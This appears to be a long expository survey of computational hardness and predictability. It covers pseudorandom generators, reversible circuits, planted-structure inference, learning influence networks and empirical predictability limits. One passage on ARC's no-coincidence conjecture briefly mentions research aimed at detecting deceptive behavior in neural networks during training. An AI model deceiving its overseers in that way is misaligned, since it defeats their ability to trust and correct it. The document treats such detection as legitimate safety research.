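A generator said to resist attack can still be weak at practical sizes. For five-input XOR-AND with n^s outputs, the best attack in *Revisiting the Concrete Security of Goldreich's Pseudorandom Generator* (2021) takes about 2^(0.25 · n^(2−s)) steps, ignoring smaller factors. With 1,000 inputs, that is 2^253 steps for 1,000 outputs but only about 2^32 for 7,900 outputs, which an ordinary computer can manage.

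XOR-MAJ has a different weakness. The majority of three random bits is 1 half the time, but if one of the bits is known to be 1, this rises to three-quarters. In *Bit-fixing Correlation Attacks on Goldreich’s Pseudorandom Generators*, Fu, Li and colleagues use this by collecting groups of outputs whose majority parts share r inputs. In about one group in 2^r, the shared inputs are all 1. The majorities in that group are then mostly 1, which leaves a set of parity equations that are mostly correct. By trying many groups and solving samples of the equations, they recovered a 256-bit input in 5.5 hours on 32 processor cores. According to *Attacks on Goldreich’s Pseudorandom Generators by Grouping and Solving*, solving the standard XOR-MAJ challenges takes at most about 2^(0.82n) eliminations, which is faster than trying every input but still exponential.

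*On the Common Bias of Majorities* (D'Antona, Méaux and Ünal, 2026) gives polynomial-time attacks with advantage n^(−n/a), where a is the number of inputs to the majority. For n = 1,000 and a = 500, the advantage is one in a million. For a = 10 it is 10^−300, so rules whose majority has few inputs are safe from these attacks.

*Time-Space Tradeoffs for Distinguishing Distributions and Applications to Security of Goldreich's PRG* (2020) proves that an algorithm with too little memory can't distinguish the outputs from random bits if it sees each output and its wiring only once, in a stream. This result requires the rule to be uncorrelated with every small set of its inputs.

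### Why well-spread wiring is not enough

Goldreich originally required only that the wiring be an expander, meaning that any small group of outputs reads nearly as many different inputs as possible. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) reports that Oliveira, Santhanam and Tell refuted the general conjecture by building expanders on which the function is insecure even with reasonable rules. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (Hair and Sahai, 2026) extended this result to XOR-MAJ with a fixed number of inputs per output and polynomially many outputs.

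Hair and Sahai's simplest construction concerns parities with errors. Each output corresponds to a point in a finite plane with q² points, and each input corresponds to a random line. An output is the parity of the input bits whose lines pass through its point. Two points share only one possible line, so small groups of outputs have few inputs in common. But each line is also the solution set of an equation, so the outputs satisfy many algebraic identities. Hair and Sahai arrange these identities in a matrix that contains only zeros when every output is correct. Each wrong bit raises the matrix's rank by at most one, while random bits almost always give it a high rank. Measuring the rank therefore distinguishes the outputs from random bits even if one output in 64 is wrong.

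Codex, an AI system from OpenAI, found the stronger construction that handles XOR-MAJ. A random wiring has no such lines, and Hair and Sahai still conjecture that XOR-MAJ is secure on random wirings. One of their two proposed encryption schemes depends on this conjecture. The hardness therefore seems to come from the wiring having no hidden structure, and low overlap alone doesn't guarantee that.

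### Random reversible circuits

Goldreich's function can lose information because several inputs may give the same output, whereas a reversible circuit gives every input a different output. The circuit applies a series of gates to n bits. Each gate acts on three bits and permutes their eight possible values in one of 8! = 40,320 ways. If the gates are random, the whole circuit soon resembles a random permutation of all 2^n states, at least to an observer who sees only a few of its outputs.

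Suppose the same random circuit is run on k different starting states. The circuit is ε-approximately k-wise independent if, for every choice of those states, the joint distribution of the k outputs is within ε of what a uniformly random permutation would give. No test of those outputs, however long it runs, can then distinguish the circuit from a random permutation with an advantage above ε.

In 1996 Timothy Gowers proved that a number of gates polynomial in n and k is enough for any fixed ε. Later work reduced the polynomial. The last column below ignores constant and logarithmic factors, as well as the dependence on ε:

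| Result | Where gates act | Gates or layers | n = 1,000, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodsky and Hoory | Any three bits | n²k² gates | 9,000,000 |
| Log-Sobolev proof, 2024 | Any three bits | nk gates | 3,000 |
| He and O'Donnell, 2024 | Neighbors on a line | nk² layers | 9,000 |
| Higher-dimensional proof, 2024 | Neighbors on a square grid | √n · k³ layers | 850 |

The second result comes from *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024), the third from *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) and the fourth from *Faster Mixing of Higher-Dimensional Random Reversible Circuits* (2024). *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (2025) gives the bounds for the line and the grid. The dependence of these bounds on n is close to the best possible. On a line, a gate moves a signal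 at most two places, so the first bit can't affect the last in fewer than about n/2 layers.

These theorems need no unproved assumption, but they apply only to observers who see k outputs and don't know the gates. Specifying one gate on 1,000 bits takes about 43 bits of information, so specifying a million gates takes about 43 million. Each observed output supplies 1,000 bits, so about 43,000 observations should be enough, in principle, to determine the circuit. After that, only the difficulty of computing the circuit from those observations could keep it unpredictable. Cryptographers conjecture that random circuits with somewhat more than n layers look like random permutations to every efficient observer.

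### Running forward, jumping ahead and looking back

Hardness results about these systems concern different tasks. One is running a system forward by calculating each step in turn. Another is jumping ahead to a later state with much less work than that takes, or in far fewer rounds on a parallel computer. A third is looking back to infer an earlier state or the rule itself.

| System | Run forward | Jump ahead | Look back |
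|---|---|---|---|
| Goldreich's function, good rule, random wiring | Easy | Only one step | Earlier state conjectured hard |
| Reversible circuit, known gates | Easy | No hardness theorem | Earlier state easy |
| Reversible circuit, unknown gates | Needs the gates | Needs the gates | Rule impossible to infer from few outputs, conjectured hard from many |
| Iterated hashing | Easy | Conjectured impossible | Earlier state conjectured hard |

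Neither the result on reversible circuits nor the one on Goldreich's function shows that forecasting a known system is hard. Anyone who knows a reversible circuit's gates can undo them in reverse order, so its past states are as easy to calculate as its future ones. Goldreich's function is easy to compute and, if the conjecture is right, hard to invert.

Iterated hashing is the clearest candidate for a system that, from typical starting states, can't be predicted faster than by running it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any string into 256 bits that look random, and we can feed each output back in as the next input. If the function were ideal, each output would be an independent random string that a forecaster could learn only by evaluating the function on that input. To start step T before finishing step T − 1, the forecaster would have to guess 256 random bits. Computing T steps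 from almost every starting point would therefore take T evaluations in a row. At ten million evaluations per second, a trillion steps would take 28 hours, even with a thousand extra processors.

A real hash function has a short program, so this proof doesn't apply to it. The evidence that it is hard to predict is that cryptographers have looked for shortcuts and failed to find any. There was the same evidence for the systems found to be weak in December 2026.

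Goldreich also asked what happens when the proposed function is iterated. With eight inputs per output and an unbiased random table, this produces a Kauffman network in which flipping one bit changes four bits in the next step on average, which puts the network well inside the chaotic phase. After three steps, a bit can depend on as many as 512 starting bits. Such a network might be irreducible for typical starting states, but nobody has proved that it is.

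Some physical growth processes look sequential but still have a shortcut. In the Eden model, a cluster grows by repeatedly crossing a random link on its boundary to an empty site. In 1994 Jonathan Machta and Raymond Greenlaw showed how to generate such clusters quickly in parallel. We can give every link a random waiting time in advance, so that each site joins the cluster when the total waiting time along the fastest path from the center has passed. A parallel computer can find all the fastest paths of up to two links, then four, then eight, so paths of a million links need only about 20 rounds.

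In internal diffusion-limited aggregation, particles leave the center one by one and wander until they reach an empty site. Cristopher Moore and Machta showed in 2000 that predicting the cluster from a given list of walks is probably hard to speed up with parallel computing in the worst case. But random walks produce nearly round clusters, so Moore and Machta's parallel algorithm starts with a round cluster and then corrects the errors. Their simulations were consistent with the number of rounds growing either as a power of log n or as a small power of n, where n is the number of particles. No similarly fast method has been found so far for ordinary diffusion-limited aggregation, in which particles arrive from outside and form branching clusters. The parallel method that Machta and coauthors published in 1997 needs a number of rounds that grows as a power of the cluster's width.

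### Averages of a random-looking state

Suppose a system's state consists of a million bits that look like fair coin tosses. No forecaster can predict any single bit better than chance. But the share of ones has a standard deviation of only 0.5/√1,000,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points, so a forecast of "50%, give or take 0.1 percentage points" is right about 95% of the time. If the bits are only pairwise independent, the standard deviation is the same and the forecast is right at least 75% of the time.

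Pseudorandomness guarantees that this forecast works. If the share of ones fell outside that range noticeably more often than for coin tosses, counting the ones would distinguish the state from a random string. The same holds for every quantity that a computer can calculate quickly from the state.

Some summaries of the whole system are still hard to forecast. For coin tosses, whether the total number of ones is odd or even is a 50–50 guess.

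The argument also fails if the dynamics amplify small imbalances, as majority rules on random networks do. If each of a million bits repeatedly takes the majority value of three randomly chosen bits, a typical starting lead of 0.05 percentage points grows until nearly all the bits agree, after about 20 steps. The guarantee doesn't cover such a state because it no longer looks random.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

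If a typical circuit behaves like a random permutation, a circuit that does something extremely improbable should have some structure that explains it. This idea also goes back to Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

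Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers reversible circuits on 3n bits. Here, a circuit is exceptional if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random permutation sends each of them to an output ending in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024. We expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the probability of getting none is roughly e^(−1,024), or 10^−445. For general n, that probability is about e^(−2^n). Some circuits, such as the one that flips every bit, are exceptional for an obvious reason.

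The conjecture is that a polynomial-time checker exists with two properties:

1. For every exceptional circuit, some advice string of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
2. For 99% of random circuits, no advice string does.

The advice serves as an explanation, but it needn't be a proof. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n. Then only 2^n different inputs to the scrambled part matter, so the chance of having no hits rises to about 1/e. The checker may accept such a circuit because of this structure, even if the circuit isn't exceptional.

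The conjecture lets the checker err on 1% of random circuits, so it doesn't imply NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. A checker that never accepted an unexceptional circuit would imply it. We can turn any formula into a reversible circuit that flips its last n bits exactly when the formula is false. This circuit is exceptional if and only if the formula has no solution, so such a checker would provide short proofs that formulas are unsolvable. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

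The center is interested in neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights, which would also be an outrageous coincidence if nothing about its weights explained it. If all such coincidences have explanations that a computer can check, it makes sense to look for one that covers a network's whole behavior, even if no human could understand it. The center hopes to use such explanations to estimate the probability of rare failures and to notice when a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also describes the hope of detecting deceptive behavior during training. The center might abandon this approach if the conjecture turned out to be false.

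Even a proof of the conjecture would show only that short advice exists for exceptional circuits, and finding that advice could still be intractable. Trained networks are also not reversible circuits, and they perform well on particular data rather than avoiding a pattern of zeros. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the center has since moved to a more practical question about simple networks with random weights. Its newer conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", is that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

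## Inferring who influences whom

A forecaster who knows a network's links and rules can at least simulate it, but often the forecaster doesn't know the links and has to infer them from data. The data may be enough to determine the links even though nobody knows a feasible way to compute them. A computational-statistical gap is a range of conditions in which this happens.

### A hidden clique

The standard example is the planted clique problem. Toss a coin for each pair of n agents, and link the pair if it comes up heads. Then choose k agents at random and link them all to one another. The task is to find those k agents given only the finished network.

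Without the planted group, the largest clique (a set of agents who are all linked to one another) has about 2 log₂ n members, or about 40 for n = 1,000,000. The expected number of cliques of 40 that arise by chance is about 10^−43, so a computer with unlimited time could find a planted clique of that size by checking all of the roughly 10^192 groups of 40. Known polynomial-time methods need a planted clique with on the order of √n members, or about 1,000.

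Counting links shows roughly where √n comes from. An agent in a network of a million has about 500,000 neighbors, with a standard deviation of 500. Belonging to a clique of 40 adds about 20 links, far fewer than the random variation. A clique of 1,000 adds about 500, or one standard deviation, which is too little to identify any single member but enough for methods that combine evidence from many agents. With a clique of 10,000, each member has about 5,000 extra links, and simply listing the 10,000 best-connected agents finds the clique.

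Researchers are still lowering the constant in front of √n. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, found a method that works for cliques larger than 0.332√n, or 332 agents in a million. The best earlier method of similar speed needed 0.607√n. The program can find smaller cliques if it also guesses a few members and searches only among their common neighbors, since each correct guess halves the rest of the network but leaves the clique intact. This takes longer. For a clique of 0.076√n, or 76 agents, the running time grows like n^4.2, which is about 10^25 steps for a million agents. The exponent keeps rising as the fraction of √n shrinks, so no method of this kind stays polynomial for cliques that grow more slowly than √n.

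The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find cliques smaller than n^(1/2 − ε), for any fixed ε > 0. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, so the existing evidence is indirect. Kunisky and Mao list several broad classes of algorithms that provably fail, including certain random searches and semidefinite programs. Like the overlap gap property, these results do not rule out other algorithms.

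### Groups in a sparse network

In the stochastic block model, n agents belong to q groups of equal size, and members of the same group are more likely to be linked. Each agent has d neighbors on average, however large the network is. In effect, each neighbor comes from the agent's own group with probability λ, and otherwise from a group chosen at random. The task is to sort agents into groups more accurately than by guessing.

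In 2011 four physicists, Aurélien Decelle, Florent Krzakala, Cristopher Moore and Lenka Zdeborová, predicted that for a fixed number of groups this is feasible when

dλ² > 1,

and infeasible when dλ² < 1. This boundary is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Suppose there are two groups and each agent has five neighbors on average. If four of them typically belong to its own group, λ is 0.6 and dλ² is 1.8, so an efficient algorithm can recover the groups. If only 3.5 do, λ is 0.4 and dλ² is 0.8.

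To see why λ is squared, suppose we know the groups of all agents exactly r steps from a given agent. There are about d^r of them, and the given agent's own group leads among them by about (dλ)^r. Random variation in that lead is about √(d^r). The ratio of the lead to this variation is (dλ²)^(r/2), which after ten steps is about 19 in the first network and 0.33 in the second. An algorithm doesn't know the groups, but it can start from random guesses, which agree slightly with the truth by chance. That agreement grows above the threshold and fades below it.

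What lies below the threshold depends on the number of groups:

| Number of groups | Recovery below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Impossible, even with unlimited computation |
| 3 or 4 | Impossible if d exceeds some constant |
| 5 or more, fixed | Sometimes possible in principle, no efficient method known |
| Growing, but far below √n | Sometimes possible in principle, low-degree polynomials fail |
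| Far above √n | Sometimes possible efficiently |

With two groups, the same threshold limits both what the data can reveal and what efficient algorithms can find, so there is no computational-statistical gap. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* proves the same for three and four groups. The proof uses a related problem on a branching tree, where a label spreads from the root with random errors and an observer tries to infer it from the labels far below. The *OpenAI Math Collection* also includes work on exact thresholds for this tree problem with three and four labels. For five or more labels, Sly (2011), in *Reconstruction for the Potts model*, proved that the distant labels can contain information about the root's label even below the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon later showed that groups in networks can also be detectable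 below this threshold.

More groups help because matching labels are then less likely to be a coincidence. Two distant descendants share a label by chance half the time when there are two labels, but with 10,000 labels, a match between different branches almost certainly means that both copied the same ancestor. Lee (2026) explains in *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* that with very many labels, inference is possible whenever dλ > 1, because a chain of faithful copies then has a fair chance of surviving to any depth. Lee proved that even very unreliable observations can be as good as exact ones in this setting, provided the tree is deep enough and the errors are spread over many wrong labels.

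For networks with a growing number of groups, Lee reports that an exponential-time algorithm succeeds if dλ > 14. Suppose each agent has 400 neighbors and λ is 0.04, so about 16 of them are in its own group. Then dλ is 16, but dλ² is only 0.64. With enough groups, the network contains enough information to recover them. In *Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound*, Chin, Mossel and colleagues (2025) gave evidence that no efficient algorithm can recover them while the number of groups stays far below √n.

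They also found that the difficulty can disappear when the number of groups, q, is far larger than √n. A rough calculation shows why. Two agents chosen at random have about d^r/n paths of length r between them, and being in the same group adds about q(dλ)^r/n. The ratio of this addition to the random variation in the number of paths is (q/√n) · (dλ²)^(r/2). When q is larger than √n, this ratio can exceed 1 even if dλ² is below 1.

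For example, with a million agents, 100 neighbors each and λ = 0.08, dλ² is again 0.64. If there are 10,000 groups, two members of the same group have about six three-step paths between them, compared with one for other pairs. With ten groups, the figures are 1.005 and one. Chin and colleagues proposed a new threshold for this many-group regime. In *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities*, Carpentier, Giraud and Verzelen (2025) proved that low-degree polynomials fail below it at every density. They settled the remaining cases above it in the sequel, *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)*.

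### Low-degree polynomials as evidence

A low-degree polynomial is a statistic that adds up many small pieces, each of which depends on only a few links. The total number of links has degree 1, and the number of triangles has degree 3. To measure how well such statistics separate networks with a planted structure (P) from purely random ones (Q), researchers calculate the low-degree advantage,

max_f (E_P f − E_Q f) / √(Var_Q f),

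where f ranges over all polynomials of degree at most D. For the planted clique with a million agents, the total number of links has a standard deviation of about 354,000. A clique of 1,000 adds about 250,000 links, so this statistic alone gives a ratio of 0.71. A clique of 40 adds 390, for a ratio of 0.001.

In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if the advantage stays bounded for degrees up to (log n)^(1+c), for some c > 0, then no polynomial-time test can reliably tell the two kinds of network apart. The conjecture requires that the random network consist of independent coin tosses, that the planted structure not depend on how the agents are numbered, and that a fixed share of the planted network's entries be replaced with fresh coin tosses. This noise excludes fragile methods such as Gaussian elimination, which solves XOR-SAT even where low-degree polynomials have no advantage.

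Researchers have applied the method to dozens of problems because the advantage is often easy to calculate, and in many cases it becomes small exactly where the best known algorithms stop working. Hopkins and others proposed a more general version, in which a bounded advantage up to degree D implies a running time of roughly n^D. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted that version in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*. They hid the values of a random polynomial in a network, using a code that tolerates both errors and a shuffling of the agents. No statistic of degree up to nearly n has any advantage when the noise is small, so the conjecture predicted an almost exponential running time, but their algorithm needs only n^(O(log n)) steps.

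That still left the polynomial-time version, which Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted in July 2026. In one of Mao's constructions, any set of up to about (log n)² links looks exactly like independent coin tosses, but a test recognizes the network in about n² steps, the time needed to read it. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a small set of agents as anchors, and write down a column of 0s and 1s for each of about √n other agents, showing which anchors it is linked to.
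2. Lengthen each column by adding the products of small sets of its entries.
3. Check whether any of the lengthened columns is a sum of others, modulo 2.

In a random network, the columns are almost certainly independent, but in Mao's network a hidden algebraic rule determines the links and makes many columns dependent. If the noise is sufficiently low, enough columns are unaffected that the dependence is still visible.

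Both counterexamples contain deliberately added algebraic structure. Nobody has found such structure in the planted clique problem or the block model, so the low-degree bounds for these problems are still useful evidence of hardness. But such bounds do not guarantee hardness under the conditions Hopkins stated, and Mao left open what natural condition would exclude such structure. Researchers still use the method with this caveat. For example, *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) treats the conjecture as a heuristic and acknowledges the 2025 refutation.

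### Snapshots and histories

So far the observer could see the links and had to infer the groups. Now suppose the links are hidden and only the agents' opinions are visible. Every so often, one of p agents updates its opinion, choosing A with a probability that depends on its neighbors' weighted opinions. Physicists call this process Glauber dynamics, and it also describes players in a coordination game who sometimes make mistakes.

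One kind of data consists of independent snapshots, each taken long after the last. Correlations between agents don't reveal links directly, because if agent 1 influences agent 2 and agent 2 influences agent 3, then agents 1 and 3 will tend to agree without any contact. Guy Bresler showed in 2015 that an efficient algorithm can still find the links if influence works in pairs, its strength is bounded, and each agent has few neighbors. But independent snapshots may be impossible to get. Two tightly knit communities with opposite opinions can take exponentially long to change sides, so snapshots taken years apart may show the same arrangement.

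Recording every update avoids this problem. In *Learning graphical models from the Glauber dynamics*, Bresler, Gamarnik and Shah (2014) gave an algorithm that finds all the links from a number of updates per agent proportional to log p. The system can start in any state and doesn't have to approach its long-run behavior first. The running time is f(d) · p² · log p, where d is now the largest number of neighbors and f depends only on d. If d stays the same, going from a thousand agents to a million therefore doubles the number of updates needed per agent.

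The order of events helps reveal influence because it provides natural experiments. Suppose agent 1 updates, agent 2 switches from A to B, and agent 1 updates again before anyone else has changed. If agent 1 chooses B more often after such switches than before, agent 2 must influence agent 1. A snapshot mixes this effect with the effects of everything that happened earlier. Two papers from 2026, *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* and *Mixing-Free and Signal-Optimal Learning of Gaussian Graphical Models from Glauber Dynamics*, study the same question for agents whose states are numbers.

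### Noisy parity

Histories help even more when influence depends on combinations of agents. Suppose one agent watches ten of 1,000 others and chooses A if an odd number of the ten hold A, but makes a mistake 10% of the time. An observer sees many rounds, with the 1,000 agents holding fresh random opinions in each, and tries to work out which ten the agent watches.

This is the noisy parity problem. About 150 rounds contain enough information to identify the ten agents, but there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. Partial guesses give no feedback. Even nine correctly identified agents show no correlation with the agent's choices, because the tenth switches the total between odd and even half the time. If the agent made no mistakes, Gaussian elimination would find the set from roughly 1,000 rounds. With a fixed rate of mistakes, the number of steps in all known methods grows as a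 power of the number of agents, and the exponent rises in proportion to the size of the hidden set.

An observer who can intervene has a much easier task. The observer fixes everyone's opinions, records the agent's choice, then flips one opinion and records the choice again. The two choices differ 82% of the time if the flipped opinion belongs to one of the ten, and 18% of the time otherwise. Fifty such comparisons for each agent, or 100,000 recorded choices, identify all ten with probability above 99%.

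Ordinary updates can serve the same purpose if agents change one at a time. In 2024 Jason Gaitonde, Ankur Moitra and Elchanan Mossel studied networks in which influence can depend on combinations of up to k agents. Learning such a network from independent snapshots is at least as hard as a version of noisy parity, and the known methods take time that grows like n to a power proportional to k. They proved that a history of Glauber updates reduces the time to about n², for fixed k and bounded influence. But time stamps alone are not enough. In the example of the ten agents, everyone's opinion changes between rounds, so a complete history is no more useful than unordered snapshots.

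### What message logs reveal

An observer with a complete log of messages between agents doesn't have to infer who communicates with whom, since each entry includes the sender and recipient. The log also makes some hidden groups easy to find. The planted clique problem is hard because half of all pairs are linked by chance. But if each of a million agents has only 20 randomly chosen contacts, the expected number of groups of five who all contact one another is about 10^−19, and a program can find any such group by checking about five billion combinations. Real networks contain many of these groups for ordinary reasons, so it is usually harder to tell which ones matter. Looser groups can also be recovered if they satisfy the Kesten–Stigum condition.

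Working out who influences whom takes more data, but the calculation can be simple. Suppose an agent chooses A 60% of the time after a sender who influences it recommends A, and 40% of the time after that sender recommends B. Suppose also that the sender's recommendations are unrelated to everything else that affects the agent. With 1,000 agents who have 20 contacts each, about 2,400 messages per pair are enough to classify all 20,000 pairs correctly with a probability of roughly 99%. Testing all 999,000 possible pairs would take only about 3,100 messages per pair.

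The assumption about unrelated recommendations often fails. Two agents may both react to a news feed that the log doesn't include, one after a minute and the other after two, so the slower agent will appear to follow the faster one. More data of the same kind won't correct this mistake, but an experiment can. If the observer replaces some of the faster agent's messages with random ones and the slower agent's behavior doesn't change, the apparent influence was spurious.

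Some rules would stay hidden even in a complete log, for example if an agent acted only on a parity of many earlier messages or on a code word produced with a secret key. Even with a perfect map of influence, the agents' random choices limit the accuracy of any forecast, regardless of computing power.

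## Measured limits of predictability in real systems

Random choices limit how accurate any forecast can be, and researchers have tried to measure that limit for phone users, epidemics, social media posts and the course of people's lives. The limit, called intrinsic predictability, is the best accuracy any forecaster could reach from a given kind of information with unlimited computation. The best-known method needs only a record of past behavior and no model of what produced it.

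### From entropy to a maximum accuracy

Suppose a forecaster knows which of N places a person was in during each past hour and has to name the next one. The entropy rate S is the average amount of information, in bits, that each new hour adds for someone who knows the whole history. It is 0 if the history always determines the next place, and log₂ N if every place is always equally likely. Fano's inequality turns S into a maximum accuracy:

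1. The best forecast names the most likely next place. If that place has probability p, the forecast is right with probability p.
2. For a given p, uncertainty is greatest when the other N − 1 places are equally likely. The entropy therefore can't exceed −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(N − 1).
3. This expression is a concave function of p, so the inequality still holds when S and p are averages over all possible histories.
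4. Once p is above 1/N, the expression falls as p rises. The value of p at which it equals S is therefore the highest possible accuracy.

Even a correct limit may be unattainable. Suppose there are five places, and the most likely one always has a probability of 80%. If the other four share the remaining 20% equally, the entropy S is 1.12 bits and the limit is exactly 80%. If one alternative has the whole 20%, S is only 0.72 bits and the limit rises to 89%, but forecasters still can't be right more than 80% of the time.

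Researchers have to estimate S from how much the record repeats itself. For each hour, a program finds the shortest run of places, starting at that hour, that has not occurred earlier in the record. If these runs average 12 hours in a record of 1,000 hours, the estimate is log₂(1,000)/12, or 0.83 bits per hour.

### The 93% limit on human movement

Song and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, applied this method to three months of records from 50,000 mobile phone users. Each call located the user only by the nearest phone tower, which covered about 3 square kilometers on average. For a typical user, about 70% of hours had no call and therefore no recorded location. They estimated what the entropy would have been with complete records, checked the procedure on 100 people whose location was known every hour, and dropped the 5,000 users with the most gaps.

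A typical user's entropy was about 0.8 bits per hour, equivalent to choosing at random between 1.74 places. Random movement among all the places a typical user visited would have given about six bits, or 64 places. For an entropy of 0.8 bits and 64 places, Fano's inequality gives an upper limit of 93% on predictability. The limits for individual users clustered tightly around this figure, and none was below 80%. People who regularly traveled hundreds of kilometers were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten.

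The study made no forecasts, so no one achieved 93% accuracy. It did test a simple rule, which guesses that a user is wherever they are most often found at that hour of the week. The rule was right about 70% of the time, rising to 90% at night. Even the 70% may be slightly optimistic, because the study apparently used the same records to identify each user's most common place and to test the rule, and three months of records with so many gaps cover each hour of the week only about four times.

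### Why the mobility limit moves

The limit depends on how large an area counts as one place and how often the forecaster must predict the location. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, review a study of GPS data in which enlarging the map squares from about 0.15 to 3 square kilometers raised the limit from 90% to 93%. Checking the location every 90 minutes instead of every five lowered the limit.

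Recording location more often raises measured predictability largely because people stay in one place for long periods. If a person moves four times a day, a forecaster who always predicts "no change" is right 83% of the time with hourly records and 99% with five-minute records, but never predicts a move. Records that contain only deliberate visits give much lower limits. In *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021), the most common limits for users of two services where people check in at places were about 40% and 50%.

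The limit also depends on the choice of N. Xu and colleagues describe a refinement that counts only the places a user has reached in a single step, since people can't move directly from their current location to every place they have ever visited. With S = 0.8, cutting N from 64 to 10 lowers the limit from 93% to 90%. On real GPS data with small squares and short intervals, the refinement reduced some limits by more than 30%.

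Errors in estimating entropy can also make the calculated limit too low. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) reports that the entropy estimate converges very slowly and is usually too high for short records or people who visit many places. If the true entropy is 0.8 bits but the estimate is 1.0, the calculated limit is 91% instead of 93%. A good enough model could then exceed the calculated limit.

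*On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) reports that recurrent neural networks beat the supposed limit, and attributes this to long-range correlations that the standard method misses. The derivation above uses the whole history and does not assume a Markov process, in which only the latest state matters, although the paper argues that Fano's inequality does. If a model beats the limit over a long test, it is more likely that the entropy estimate was too high or that the model had extra information, such as the time of day.

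Simple models can also come close to the limit of predictability. Xu and colleagues describe a study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire, in which a model that used only the previous location predicted the next day's location with over 90% accuracy. A more sophisticated algorithm could improve only slightly on that accuracy for records like these.

### Epidemics and ecosystems

Fano's inequality requires a list of possible next states, which is awkward for numbers such as weekly case counts. Permutation entropy uses only the order of the values. For example, the counts 5, 9, 14, 20, 17, 11, 6 contain five runs of three consecutive weeks, of which two rise, two fall, and one peaks in the middle. The entropy of these shares is 1.52 bits, or 59% of the maximum for the six possible orderings. The predictability score is one minus this fraction, or 0.41. The score is 1 for a series that only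 rises and about 0 for a long series of random numbers.

Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, calculated this score for nine diseases, including measles, influenza and dengue, from more than 25 years of weekly data from US states. Most diseases looked predictable over periods about as long as a single outbreak, but the score fell for every disease as the period grew longer. In most systems studied this way, even chaotic ones, more data leaves predictability unchanged or improves it. Scarpino and Petri suggest that the rules of an epidemic change as people gain immunity, alter their behavior or get vaccinated, so old data in effect describes a different system.

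Measles became less predictable after vaccination began. Scarpino and Petri argue that this can't simply reflect the fall in cases, because permutation entropy depends on the order of the counts, not their size. But small counts are noisier, and noise changes their order. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* shows that recording only a fraction of infections raises the permutation entropy of eight of these diseases. Poor surveillance may therefore cause some of the apparent unpredictability of epidemics.

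The measure needs checking against real forecasts, because a score of 0.41 doesn't mean that forecasts will be right 41% of the time. Frank Pennekamp and colleagues did this for ecology in 2019 and found that forecasts tended to have larger errors when permutation entropy was higher, both in simulations and in 461 ecological time series. Ecologists can use this relationship to find series whose forecasts are worse than their entropy would suggest, where a better model might help.

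### The spread of posts on Twitter

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to predict how often other users would share a post, using only what was known before it appeared. Their dataset contained 852 million posts with links from 51 million users. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the average.

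A post's content was almost useless for prediction, with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the author, such as follower count, gave an R² of nearly 0.2. Adding the author's past success raised this to 0.42, or 0.48 for posts with complete data, and past success alone did almost as well as everything combined. Models that use data from the first hours of a post's spread do much better, but this is a different task because the spread has already begun.

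To find out how much of the remaining error was chance, Martin and colleagues simulated eight billion cascades on an artificial network of seven million users. Each user who shared a post passed it to each neighbor with a fixed probability. They repeated the same post from the same author 1,000 times to measure how much the outcome varied by chance. A forecaster who knew everything except the random draws could reach an R² of at most about 0.93 if all posts were equally infectious, but only 0.60 if infectiousness varied by just 15% around its average. The limit probably fell because the most infectious posts have the largest and most variable cascades. Forecasters who know a post's infectiousness only approximately do worse.

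Martin and colleagues concluded that the realistic limits on predictive accuracy are probably close to what they achieved. This is plausible but uncertain, because nobody measured how much the infectiousness of real posts varies. The simulation also treats every decision to share as a random draw, although knowing more about the users might make some of those decisions predictable.

### Why life outcomes resist prediction

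*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge. The 160 teams that submitted models tried to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades, material hardship and eviction, from data collected between birth and age nine. The training data covered 2,121 families, with 12,942 variables for each. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

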